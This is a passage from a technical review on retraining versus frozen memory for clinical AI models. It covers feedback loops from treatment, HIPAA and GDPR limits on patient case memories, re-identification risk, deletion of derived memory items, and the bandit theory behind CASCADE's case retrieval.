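Measured accuracy is also misleading here. On the untreated patients of year 1, the model's AUROC would be 0.84. In year 2, when its use saves 48 people from collapse, the AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing, because patients with high lactate are now no more likely to collapse than other patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* reaches the same conclusion by analysis, finding that worse discrimination after deployment may indicate benefit and that a model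 can do harm without losing accuracy. Some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured could therefore reflect successful treatment, since those systems were in routine use. This does not apply to the infection model at Michigan, because clinicians never saw its scores.

Developers have encountered this problem in deployed systems. General practitioners in Scotland can see their patients' scores from SPARRA, a model that predicts emergency admissions, and may act to lower the risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies these interventions as a practical difficulty in developing the next version. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes a sepsis alarm in one hospital's emergency department, leaves the problem to future work.

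### The simulation by Vaid and colleagues

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, estimated the size of the effect using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. The study appeared in a journal in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. In the main experiment, they divided intensive-care records from a Boston hospital into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model on one period to predict death and simulated its use in the next. For some of the patients the model correctly flagged in that second period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if treatment had saved them. Then they retrained and recalibrated the model and repeated the procedure.

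The share of correct alarms that prevented a death, which the study calls the effective intervention rate, ranged from 5% to 75%. The study reset the alarm threshold after each update so that the model would catch 90% of deaths.

Even at 5%, a single round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so the share of survivors who would have triggered a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, even though the researchers had recalibrated them each time.

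These losses are large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of them. To represent neglect by staff, the simulation also changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients whom the model correctly predicted would survive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise have died and the specificity was 0.60, its average without any intervention. An effective intervention rate of 5% would then prevent four or five deaths, while neglect would add about five.

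The added deaths probably damage the model more than the prevented ones. They occur among patients who looked safe, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must lower its threshold and flag many more survivors. The averages fit this explanation, since specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at an intervention rate of 5%, but only to 0.41 at 50%. If prevented deaths were the main cause, a tenfold increase in the intervention rate should have lowered specificity further. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, but their headline figures include the effect of neglect. They also left earlier changes to outcomes in place when they evaluated the models, so some of the measured loss may come from counting prevented deaths as false alarms.

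A second experiment tested whether using one model can degrade the training data for another. The researchers simulated the use of a kidney-injury model at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York, then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 50%, interventions based on the kidney model prevented 185 of these deaths in the simulation, and the new model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83. This effect is milder, but it could accumulate in a hospital that runs many models.

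The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they gave the model data on which patients' doctors had acted on a prediction, but the model came to rely too heavily on that information. In the other, they dropped those patients from the training data, which left fewer examples of the outcome the model has to learn to predict. Neither remedy fully restored performance, and both require a record of which predictions the doctors followed. A hospital without such a record might have to discard every patient who triggered an alarm.

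This feedback loop affects diagnostic models less because, as Vaid and colleagues point out, treatment can't change what a patient already had when the model made its prediction. A blood test that confirms carbon monoxide poisoning remains a valid label however well the patient recovers. An agent that names diagnoses, like SEA, is therefore more exposed to selective labels than to the feedback loop. But freezing an agent's weights doesn't protect it if it predicts what will happen next. A case memory that stored "alarm raised, no collapse" as a mistake would mislead the model just as retraining does, unless the record also included the treatment.

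### False alarms that come true

Treatment can also make a wrong prediction come true. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch from curative treatment to palliative care, and the patient then dies. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays in which about 10% of patients died. They set the initial false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flags, at 20%. In the basic version, doctors trusted the model completely, so every false positive became a death in the data for the next update.

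The study compared three random forests, which are models built from many decision trees. The model retrained every year on correct outcomes did best. The model left unchanged after its first two years of data did much worse, and the model retrained on outcomes that earlier versions had corrupted did worse still. In a similar test with logistic regression, the AUROC stayed level while the false positive rate kept climbing.

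The assumption is extreme. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would have died anyway, and the model would cause 180 more deaths in its first round. An intensive-care unit would notice its mortality nearly tripling. Adam and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case analysis, and Vaid and colleagues call the assumptions in this earlier research unrealistic. When doctors followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time, the false positive rate rose more slowly.

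Earlier research on intensive-care data had found that refitting on only the past year's data worked best, because the model adapted quickly to a new record system. With the feedback loop, this became one of the worst methods, and refitting on all data, including the original training set, was among the best. A hospital therefore has to weigh quick adaptation against protection from its own model's errors. Dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which no real hospital could identify.

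In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues tested which design choices make the problem worse. They still assumed that every false alarm becomes a positive label in the training data. They set aside, as a separate problem, cases where an alarm leads to care that prevents the outcome. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, logistic regression deteriorated much less than a neural network with four hidden layers, although the network was the better model when the labels were clean. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. More frequent updates did extra harm only when old records dropped out of the training set over time.

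None of the methods tested could reliably pick out the corrupted labels, so the paper suggests asking clinicians for their opinion before and just after they see a prediction, for a random sample of patients. This would show how much the model influences decisions, which a silent trial can't do because nobody acts on the predictions. The hospital could then leave unreliable cases out of the next update.

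### An estimate from a working alarm

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, based their assumptions on CHARTwatch, a system that since October 2020 has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians described 36 as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next.

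The team then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. In the scenario closest to the hospital's experience, with an effective intervention rate of 10%, each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%. Vaid and colleagues found a far larger loss at half that intervention rate. Removing patients who had triggered an alert but not deteriorated may reduce the bias further.

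The result comes from a conference poster about one hospital, and the retraining was simulated. It is still the most realistic estimate of the three, and it suggests that a hospital can retrain a model like CHARTwatch once without much harm. But the losses add up, so a hospital that retrains every few months needs to keep checking for them.

### What retraining can erase

Catastrophic forgetting is mainly a risk when developers continue to train an existing model on new data alone. Refitting a small model on old and new patients together keeps the old cases in the training data. For large models, developers often don't have the old data or can't afford to repeat the whole training.

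*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from eye care. In one, a model outlined the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, on cross-sectional scans. Its developers had trained it on healthy eyes, and it performed much worse on eyes with age-related macular degeneration. In one scan it wrongly labelled a detached layer of tissue as the choroid. Fine-tuning on newly annotated scans corrected the error in that scan.

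The other model, trained almost a decade ago on scans from one type of device, made errors on scans from another. The team retrained it partly on labels the model had generated for the new images, with artificial noise added to make it more robust. This can save a lot of annotation, but the model may also learn the errors in those labels.

Both repairs worked on the scans shown, but hospitals still have little guidance on when to retrain or how much data to collect. Ong and colleagues ask how many annotated scans each stage of the disease requires, and how to teach a model about diseased eyes without making it worse on healthy ones. They also list as open questions how to predict a model's decline, how far performance should fall before retraining, and how retraining affects fairness between groups of patients. They cite one study in which continual learning generalised better than occasional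 fine-tuning, and both did better than the original model.

An update can also make some patients worse off without changing the model's average accuracy. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that updating a clinical model, though necessary, may introduce new risks. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each get 900 yes-or-no decisions right for the same 1,000 patients. If they make their 100 mistakes on different patients, their decisions differ for 200 patients. Before switching versions, a hospital would have to check which decisions changed, especially for its recurring subtypes.

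### Models that a hospital does not control

Many hospitals don't own the models they use. Davis and colleagues report that licences may forbid local recalibration as well as retraining, and that vendors often document their training methods too poorly for anyone else to repeat them. A hospital needs only the model's scores and its own patients' outcomes to recalibrate, so the obstacle to recalibration is contractual. Vendors can remove that obstacle, as Epic did when it let hospitals tune its second sepsis model on their own patients. A language model that returns only the name of a diagnosis gives the hospital no score to recalibrate.

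Small hospitals also have too little data to retrain some models, even ones they own. If a clinic sees 100 patients a month and 2% of them have a given outcome, it records 24 such outcomes a year. That might be enough to roughly adjust a model's intercept, but not to refit a model with 47 inputs, the number Adam and colleagues used in 2020. Davis and colleagues suggest that such organisations could pool data through regional exchanges, where privacy rules allow it.

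Retraining isn't simple even for a model's owners. SPARRA's developers trained its fourth version in a secure data environment and could not take the trained model out, because it might have leaked patient information. They had to rebuild the data processing from scratch elsewhere and train the model again. They could not reproduce the training exactly, so they compared the AUROC and calibration of the two trained models.

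### Where retraining is feasible

The claim that continuous retraining is infeasible is too strong for small risk models. A large hospital that owns its model, learns outcomes within days and employs data analysts can recalibrate the model with little effort and refit it once or twice a year. If the model prompts treatment, the hospital also needs to record which alarms staff acted on, and it should interpret a fall in measured accuracy cautiously. The studies give little reason to freeze a model that predicts an outcome such as admission, which the hospital records quickly and for every patient.

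The claim holds much better for a small clinic working alone, and for any hospital whose vendor neither updates the model nor permits local changes. It is most convincing for agents built on large language models. Few hospitals can change the weights of such a model, fine-tuning may erase abilities that nobody thinks to retest, and confirmed diagnoses arrive late and for only some patients. A memory avoids the first two problems but still depends on those diagnoses.

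## Privacy law and patient data held in memory

Li and colleagues name privacy as one reason hospitals often can't retrain a model during use, and they give the model a memory instead. But a case memory consists of patient records. HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union restrict a hospital's use of such records according to the purpose, the amount used and who receives them. Neither law has an exemption for records that are stored in a text file beside a model instead of being used to train it.

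### HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital generally needs a patient's authorization to use or disclose identifiable health information unless an exception applies, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations*. One exception is for "health care operations". *Definitions*, in the online text of the regulation (eCFR), includes quality assessment and improvement in these operations, as long as generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study.

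A hospital therefore has a good argument that it doesn't need its patients' consent if it retrains its sepsis model or keeps a case memory to improve their care. The same work is research if the hospital's main aim is to learn something that applies to hospitals in general. The hospital then needs the patients' authorization, a waiver from a review board or another permitted route, as d3rx's *HIPAA De-Identification Standard (45 CFR 164.514(a)-(b))* summarises.

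Even for a permitted purpose, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the minimum patient data necessary. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment from this limit. An AI company is not normally a health care provider, so the limit applies to what a hospital sends to a remote model.

The company also needs a contract. J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces the rule that an outside service may use patient data only as its contract permits. With few exceptions, the service may not do anything with the data that would be illegal for the hospital. When the contract ends, the service must return or destroy the data if feasible. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* extends the same restrictions to subcontractors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also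 requires the service to incorporate corrections to patients' records. A vendor that hosts an agent's memory should therefore be able to find any single hospital's or patient's records in it.

HIPAA does not restrict data once a hospital has properly de-identified it. John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert* describes two ways to do this. Under the first, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes eighteen categories of information, including names, nearly all address details below the level of a state, and dates more exact than the year. The record of the man with carbon monoxide poisoning would lose the month and the block of flats, the facts that made it most relevant to his neighbour nine days later.

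Under the second, an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small". No regulation sets a figure for this, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), and some experts put a time limit on their certificates because risks change. A growing memory needs such a limit more than a fixed dataset does, because the expert has not assessed the patient data added after certification.

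HIPAA gives patients no general right to have a record deleted. They can ask to see and correct records in the "designated record set", which includes any identifiable records that the hospital uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. A case memory that helps diagnose later patients seems to fit that description. If it does, the man could ask to see his entry.

### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing health data unless an exception in Article 9 applies. The exceptions include medical care, the management of health services, and research with safeguards. Several of them depend on national law, so a memory that is lawful in one member state may need further permission in another. Article 5 also requires any new use of the data to be compatible with the hospital's original purpose for collecting them. Scientific research counts as compatible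 if the safeguards are in place, so classifying the work as research can help a European hospital meet this requirement, whereas under HIPAA it adds requirements.

Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, with no general exception for treatment. An outside company that processes data for a hospital must follow the hospital's documented instructions and, under Article 28, delete or return the data when the service ends. If the company starts deciding what to use the data for, it takes on the full legal responsibilities of a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

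Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the data remain personal. Because the GDPR uses this test rather than a list of details to remove, a record that meets Safe Harbor in the United States might still be personal data in the EU.

Patients in the EU have a right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR. It applies, for example, when the hospital no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when a patient withdraws the consent the hospital relied on. Exceptions cover legal duties to keep records, some public-health purposes, and research that erasure would seriously impair. A hospital usually has to keep a patient's medical record, but a copy in an agent's memory serves a different purpose, so the duty to keep the record doesn't obviously justify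 keeping the copy.

### Law, caution and licences

Neither law bans a hospital from retraining a model on its own patients' records. Under both, however, a hospital can't use identifiable records for research without a legal route, or give them to an AI company without the required contract. A company that receives the records can't use them for its own purposes.

Much of the remaining reluctance is probably caution. It is hard to tell improvement from research, especially if staff hope to publish their results, and no published threshold defines a "very small" risk. Officials get into serious trouble if they approve a project that later leaks data, but rarely for refusing a lawful one.

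A dataset's licence can also limit which models can be used with patient data. Guo and colleagues tested CASCADE, which selects past cases to show a fixed model, on 12 single-turn tasks. Three of these, including medication recommendation, used MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with gemini-2.0-flash, a commercial Google model that they could reach only through its online interface, they left out all three because of the dataset's licensing restrictions.

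The licence doesn't seem to rule out every commercial model. In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC records in experiments with a remote GPT model. They followed guidance from PhysioNet, which distributes the data, by accessing the model through Microsoft's Azure service and opting out of human review.

### How a few facts identify a patient

Removing names from a memory doesn't make it anonymous. Wang and colleagues measured how easily clinical facts single out a patient by comparing them with a registry of 205,504 people who had visited an emergency department. If Q is the set of facts that someone has learned from one visit, then

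k(Q) = number of patients in the registry who match every fact in Q

and a small k means that the patient is easy to find. For several visits, k counts only the patients who match all of them.

In one of their experiments, a small model inside the hospital sent requests for advice to a larger remote model. It was instructed to protect privacy, but its messages still revealed about six identifying facts per visit, such as the patient's age, vital signs and main complaint. The median k was 12, and it dropped to 1 when the researchers linked each patient's visits.

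Linking a patient's visits makes the patient easier to identify because each visit shortens the list of patients who could match. Suppose the facts from any one visit fit 4,000 of the 205,504 patients. If the facts from different visits were independent, about 78 patients would match two visits, and one or two would match three. In practice more would match, because a patient's age and sex hardly change between visits.

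A case memory can be more revealing than these messages, because it keeps whole cases and may hold several from one patient. Patients with rare diseases are easier to identify. In a town of 50,000, about five people have a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and knowing the patient's sex and age to within a decade will often leave only one. The main reason for having a memory is to handle subtypes that the model keeps missing, and these may well be similarly rare.

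If the carbon monoxide agent uses a model on a vendor's servers, the software sends the vendor the man's record along with the woman's notes, and sends his record again for every later patient with similar symptoms. Retraining a model inside the hospital would not send any patient data to the vendor.

### Deleting one of three patients

A rule can stay in use after the record it came from is deleted. Suppose the agent wrote this rule: "In the heating season, test for carbon monoxide when headache and nausea come without fever, or when housemates are ill too." It drew on three patients: the man, the woman from his block, and a student, the only one with ill housemates. The software later used the rule to write a winter triage checklist. The student then asks the hospital to delete her data, and the hospital agrees. If staff delete only her record, the rule and the checklist stay in use with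 the clause about housemates, which came from her case.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a way to deal with this. Their software, MemoRepair, needs a record of which stored items went into each derived one. It would handle the student's request as follows:

1. Follow the links from her record to everything derived from it, here the rule and the checklist.
2. Withdraw all three items at once, so that the agent can't retrieve them during the repair.
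3. Write a new rule from the two remaining records, and a new checklist from the new rule. If the remaining records don't support a rule, leave it out.
4. Test the new versions.
5. Put a new version into use only if it passes and any rebuilt item it depends on has passed too.

The new rule would probably lose the clause about housemates, even though the clause is good medical advice. A doctor could restore it based on a published guideline.

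Rebuilding takes computing time, so MemoRepair selects the items that are worth it. It maximises

Σ_i (w_i − λ × c_i) × x_i

where x_i is 1 if it rebuilds item i and 0 if not, w_i is the item's value, c_i is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost counts. It can't select an item without also selecting the rebuilt items that it needs. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.3. Suppose the rule has a value of 1 and a cost of 5, and the checklist has a value of 2 and a cost of 2. The rule scores −0.5 and would not be worth rebuilding by itself. The checklist scores 1.4 but needs the rule, and together they score 0.9, so MemoRepair rebuilds both.

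The researchers tested MemoRepair on two benchmarks for general-purpose agents, one covering the use of software tools and the other long series of connected tasks. After a deletion, six existing memory systems left between 70% and 90% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the record of links is complete.

It restored much less than it withdrew. After deletions, it rebuilt 22.4% of the candidate items in the first benchmark and 5.1% in the second. Attempting every feasible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. It rebuilt more items after corrections, 45.1% and 33.1%, because the corrected record can replace the old one. Neither benchmark contains clinical rules, so the proportions in a hospital could be quite different.

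Missing links are the main weakness. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. One missing link can hide everything derived through it. If an item depends on a record through a chain of 19 links, for example, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^19, or about 17%. A hospital would have to log every case it shows the model when the model writes a rule, even cases that may not have influenced the result.

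The law may not require all of this, because the right to erasure covers personal data and a general rule about carbon monoxide doesn't identify the student. But a rule distilled from a single patient with a rare disease could identify that patient, which would make the rule itself personal data. The links are sensitive too, because they show which patients contributed to which rule.

Deleting data is still much easier from a memory than from weights. Zhao and colleagues also tested an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a model, and measured how well it suppressed deleted material. Repairing only the stored items raised the score from 8.7% to 12.5%. When they also adjusted the adapter's weights to make it forget, the score was 86.4%. Retraining on the remaining data reached 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computing as that adjustment. The difficulty of deleting data from weights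 is the best privacy argument for keeping a model frozen. This argument applies less to CASCADE, because the small model that selects its cases keeps learning from patients.

### Rules from a simulator

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by building the AI's memory without real patients' data. *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SELSM, a system that does this for agents that look up results, order drugs and write referrals in electronic record systems. SELSM uses models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

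The agent first practises in a simulated record system, attempting each training task three times. A second language model judges every step and writes a general rule about what was right or wrong. The rules must not contain patient identifiers, specific system addresses or fixed values from the task. During use, the software finds the five training tasks most similar to the current one and searches their steps for the one closest to the agent's current situation. It then shows the agent the rule for that step.

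On 300 test tasks, the average success rate of three models rose from 41.2% to 60.9%, and the best model's rate rose from 48.7% to 71.3%. A-Mem, a memory method that keeps more of the raw interaction, lowered the average to 30.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to irrelevant memories that share vocabulary with the task. The two methods also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a memory can leave out patient details without becoming less useful for this kind of work.

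Yang and colleagues state that they removed these details to make the rules reusable, not to protect privacy. Patients' privacy is protected because the rules come from a simulator and the model runs locally. But an agent can't learn from a simulator what the simulator's designers don't know, such as that the heaters in one block of flats are faulty. SELSM can help a model adapt to a hospital's software, but to adapt to drift among the hospital's patients, the model would still have to learn from their cases. SELSM has also been tested in only one simulator and not in a working hospital.

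### Lessons that stay in the hospital

PrivMeSA instead lets a small local model consult a stronger remote one. To get advice on an emergency case, the local model first sends a question to a memory inside the hospital. If the memory has no suitable lesson, the local model can reword the question and send it to one of three remote specialists, all instances of the same GPT model with different instructions. The specialists may request more information, including the patient's job or address. After the case, another local model turns each exchange into a general lesson, such as which diagnosis code to use for uncomplicated influenza.

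Wang and colleagues trained the local model before deployment, rewarding it for correct answers, for withholding personal details and for keeping k high. They added invented names, jobs, employers, addresses and relatives to the de-identified records to see which details would leak. The table compares PrivMeSA with two untrained systems. Delegation consults the same specialists under privacy instructions, and PAPILLON rewrites each message before sending it. Accuracy is the average over three tasks: predicting the diagnosis, whether the patient will go home, and whether the hospital will record a procedure.

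| Local model | System | Accuracy | Cases that sent a personal detail | Visits with k of 10 or less | Patients with k of 10 or less, visits linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Delegation | 56.4% | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PAPILLON | 52.6% | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Delegation | 42.5% | 98.0% | 74% | 99% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PAPILLON | 42.0% | 79.9% | 42% | 91% |
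| Granite 4.2 8B | PrivMeSA | 58.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The protection came from training, not from the memory. With the same design but an untrained Gemma model and an empty memory, the system sent a personal detail in 90.3% of cases. Training also had to include specialists who asked intrusive questions. A model trained without such questions gave away a detail in 80.8% of cases when the test included them.

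To measure what the memory added, Wang and colleagues ran the trained Gemma model through 897 visits with an initially empty memory. By the end, the memory held 1,062 lessons, and the model had sent 15% fewer messages than the same model without a memory. Accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points higher in any quarter of the run. The lessons came from the remote model's advice, not from confirmed diagnoses, so the memory could keep any mistakes in that advice. The researchers measured only what left the hospital and did not test whether the lessons themselves could identify a patient.

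A hospital that sends nothing to the remote model would lose a little accuracy. The Gemma model reached 56.2% when the researchers trained it to work alone, 3 points less than when it consulted the remote model. The remote model scored 62.3% when it had the whole record.

### Federated learning

Hospitals that want to learn from one another's patients without exchanging records can use federated learning. Each site trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends only the change in weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving larger sites more influence, and returns the new model to every site.

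Federated learning keeps the records at each site, but the updates can still reveal something about them, so sites may need to add noise or encrypt what they send. It is still a form of retraining, so it needs the same testing and access to the weights. Deleting a patient's data is harder than with a memory because each patient's influence spreads into the weights at every site. However, a federated model can learn from diseases that any one hospital rarely sees, which a local memory can't do.

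### Protecting a memory

Stored patient records can leak through an agent's answers, and the surest protection is to store less. To help the woman, the man's entry needed his symptoms, the wrong answer, the correct diagnosis and perhaps the faulty heater, but not his name or date of birth. The software should also check who is asking before it retrieves a record, because the model can't reveal one it never received.

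Entries should have an expiry date, which limits how much a leak can expose and clears out facts that are no longer true. Deletions have to reach every memory snapshot, or saved version that staff can restore. Otherwise, restoring last month's version would bring the student's record back.

A hospital could also require each rule to be based on a minimum number of patients. Wang and colleagues chose their threshold of ten to match a policy of the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which hides any count below 11 in published data. Under that standard, the hospital couldn't use the carbon monoxide rule until it had more cases, because the rule is based on only three patients. A clinic that sees two patients a month with a condition would need five and a half months to collect 11 cases, and the model could keep missing the condition in the meantime.

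## Learning which past cases to reuse: theory and comparison with weight updates

Guo and colleagues' system, CASCADE, learns from feedback which stored records lead a frozen model to right answers. Similar wording alone is a poor basis for choosing a record, because cases that read alike can have different causes. Headache and nausea, for example, can mean either a virus or a faulty heater.

### One round of CASCADE

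Each new case goes through five steps:

1. **Retrieve.** A fixed embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, finds the 32 most similar stored cases. A small trainable model, the reranker, reads each of them alongside the new case and picks one.
2. **Reuse and revise.** The frozen language model reads the new case and the chosen one, and adapts the old answer.
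3. **Get feedback.** The software learns only whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0).
4. **Update the reranker.** The software adjusts its estimate of how useful the chosen record was.
5. **Retain.** If the answer was right, the new case and its answer go into the memory. If it was wrong, the memory stays as it was.

The size of the update in step 4 depends on how far the result was from the reranker's estimate. Suppose the reranker estimated a 67% chance of a right answer. A wrong answer gives an error of 0.67 and lowers the estimate for similar pairs of cases, while a right answer gives an error of 0.33 and raises the estimate by less. The software updates the reranker's last layer after every case and the rest of it after every 32 cases.

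Step 5 is a weakness on recurring subtypes. Suppose the model gets 5% of cases right on some subtype, no other record helps, and a clinic sees two such patients a month. The memory will gain its first record of that subtype after 20 patients on average, or ten months. If a doctor entered the right diagnosis each time, the memory would gain that record from the first patient.

### Bandits and regret

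The theory behind the reranker comes from a gambling problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that pay out at different unknown rates. Each pull gives information only about the machine pulled. The gambler can exploit the machine that has paid best so far or explore one that might be better. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees a clue before each pull about which machine is best for that pull.

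In CASCADE, the new patient is the clue and the 32 candidate records are the machines. The software receives feedback on whether the model was right with the record it was shown, but not on what the model would have answered with the other 31.

Regret measures what the gambler loses by not knowing the best choice in advance. After T patients it is

R_T = expected value of Σ_t [r(x_t, y*_t) − r(x_t, y_t)]

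where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, y_t is the agent's answer and y*_t is the best possible answer. If every case has a right answer, regret is simply the expected number of mistakes.

A method is "no-regret" if R_T / T approaches zero as T grows. An agent whose error rate stays at 20% has a regret of 20 after 100 patients and 2,000 after 10,000, so its average regret never falls. If regret grew with the square root of T, it might be 10 after 100 patients and 100 after 10,000, and the error rate would fall from 10% to 1%.

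Guo and colleagues split the regret for each patient into two parts:

coverage gap = 1 − chance of a right answer with the best stored record

retrieval regret = chance with the best stored record − chance with the record shown

Suppose again that the model identifies the woman's carbon monoxide poisoning 80% of the time when given the man's corrected record and 5% of the time when given an irrelevant one. Before his record is stored, the coverage gap is 0.95 and the retrieval regret is zero, because no choice of record would help. After it is stored, the coverage gap is 0.20. If the software still retrieves an irrelevant record for her, the retrieval regret is 0.75. Storing more cases reduces the coverage gap, while training the reranker reduces the retrieval regret.

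### The selection rule

CASCADE shows the model the candidate with the highest value of

estimated value + α × uncertainty

where α sets how much the software explores. Suppose case A has an estimated value of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and case B has 0.60 and 0.20.

| α | Case A | Case B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 0.620 | A |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.800 | B |

The choice changes at an α of about 0.67. (In CASCADE the estimated value is a score that the software converts to a probability with an S-shaped curve, so 0.70 means a 67% chance of success.)

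The uncertainty is

√(fᵀ A⁻¹ f), with A = λI + Σ f_s f_sᵀ

where f is the reranker's numerical description of the new case and the candidate together, the sum runs over all pairs it has chosen so far, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant, 0.1 in the experiments. If f were a single number equal to 1, the uncertainty would be 1/√(0.1 + n) after n similar choices. It would start at 3.16, drop to 0.95 after one choice and reach 0.10 after a hundred.

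### Exploring on a patient

If the estimated values in the example were chances of a correct diagnosis, showing the model case B would lower the current patient's chance by 10 percentage points, and only later patients could benefit from what the software learned. Exploring is still far from random guessing, because the model reads the patient's notes and may ignore a poor precedent. But a hospital would have to justify knowingly giving someone a slightly worse chance.

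In the experiments, exploration barely improved accuracy. Averaged over 12 tasks, CASCADE answered 66.68% of cases correctly with exploration and 66.37% without it. Even that gap overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried ten values of α on each task. A hospital could turn exploration off by setting α to zero, with almost no loss of accuracy.

For many diagnoses, the software could learn which records help without experimenting on patients. Once a blood test has confirmed carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, it could give the frozen model the same notes again with each of the 32 candidate records in turn and check which ones lead to the right answer. This takes 32 extra runs of the model and puts no patient at risk. It works only for patients whose diagnosis someone confirms, and it doesn't work for treatments, because nobody knows how a patient would have done on another drug.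 CASCADE doesn't do this because its designers assumed it would get feedback only on the answer it gave.

The software can also ask a doctor. Guo and colleagues tested a version that could obtain the right answer for 10% of cases. Asking when no stored case looked useful raised the success rate by 8.8% in relative terms, compared with 5.6% for asking at random. If the researchers counted the doctor's answers as successes, random questions would have raised the rate by about 5.6% even if the agent had learned nothing from them. The larger gain from targeted questions may also come mostly from asking about cases the agent would have got wrong. Even so, targeting could help a hospital decide which patients to refer to a doctor.

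### The no-regret theorem

Guo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CASCADE's regret grows no faster than

max{ T^((d − 1)/d), (B/κ) × √T } for d > 1

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term bounds the coverage gap and the second the retrieval regret. Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the cases, roughly the number of independent ways in which they differ. B reflects how far the reranker's estimates are from the true values, and κ is the smallest slope of the S-shaped curve. If d is 1 or less, only the second term matters.

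Both terms grow more slowly than T, so the average regret goes to zero, but possibly very slowly. The average coverage gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many patients. That is 4 times as many if d is 2 and 1,024 times as many if d is 10, which means a clinic that had seen 1,000 patients would have to see about a million. The researchers don't estimate d for any of their tasks.

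The proof also rests on assumptions that medicine can violate:

- **Similar cases have similar answers.** The chance of a wrong answer is at most a constant times the distance between the new case and the stored one.
- **The model always has some chance.** For any case and any record shown, it answers correctly with at least some minimum probability p_min.
- **The mix of cases never changes.** Cases arrive independently from one fixed distribution, and every kind of case recurs often enough.
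- **The value of a record never changes.** The chance of success with a given case and record stays the same, and the reranker's network meets several technical conditions.

Patients with identical notes can have different diseases, which conflicts with the assumption about similar cases. That assumption implies that the model must be right whenever a stored success has exactly the same notes as the new patient. In the cold week described earlier, 14% of patients with headache and nausea but no fever had carbon monoxide poisoning. If the notes contained nothing else, the best single answer would be wrong for those 14% however many records the memory held, and regret would keep growing with T. An agent that could order a blood test would avoid this, because the result would make the notes differ.

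The minimum probability determines how long the agent needs to get started. The proof treats the first

t₀ = (8/p_min) × ln(32/(δ × p_min)) + 1

cases as complete losses, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ at 5%, that is 116 cases if p_min is 50%, and 1,515 if it is 5%. If the model never gets some recurring subtype right, p_min is zero and there is no guarantee at all. This is the situation that worried SEA's designers.

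The proof also assumes that the stored cases are a random sample of all cases, but CASCADE keeps only its successes, so easy cases are overrepresented. This gap can be fixed because each case has at least a p_min chance of entering the memory, which is enough to give the same rate of growth.

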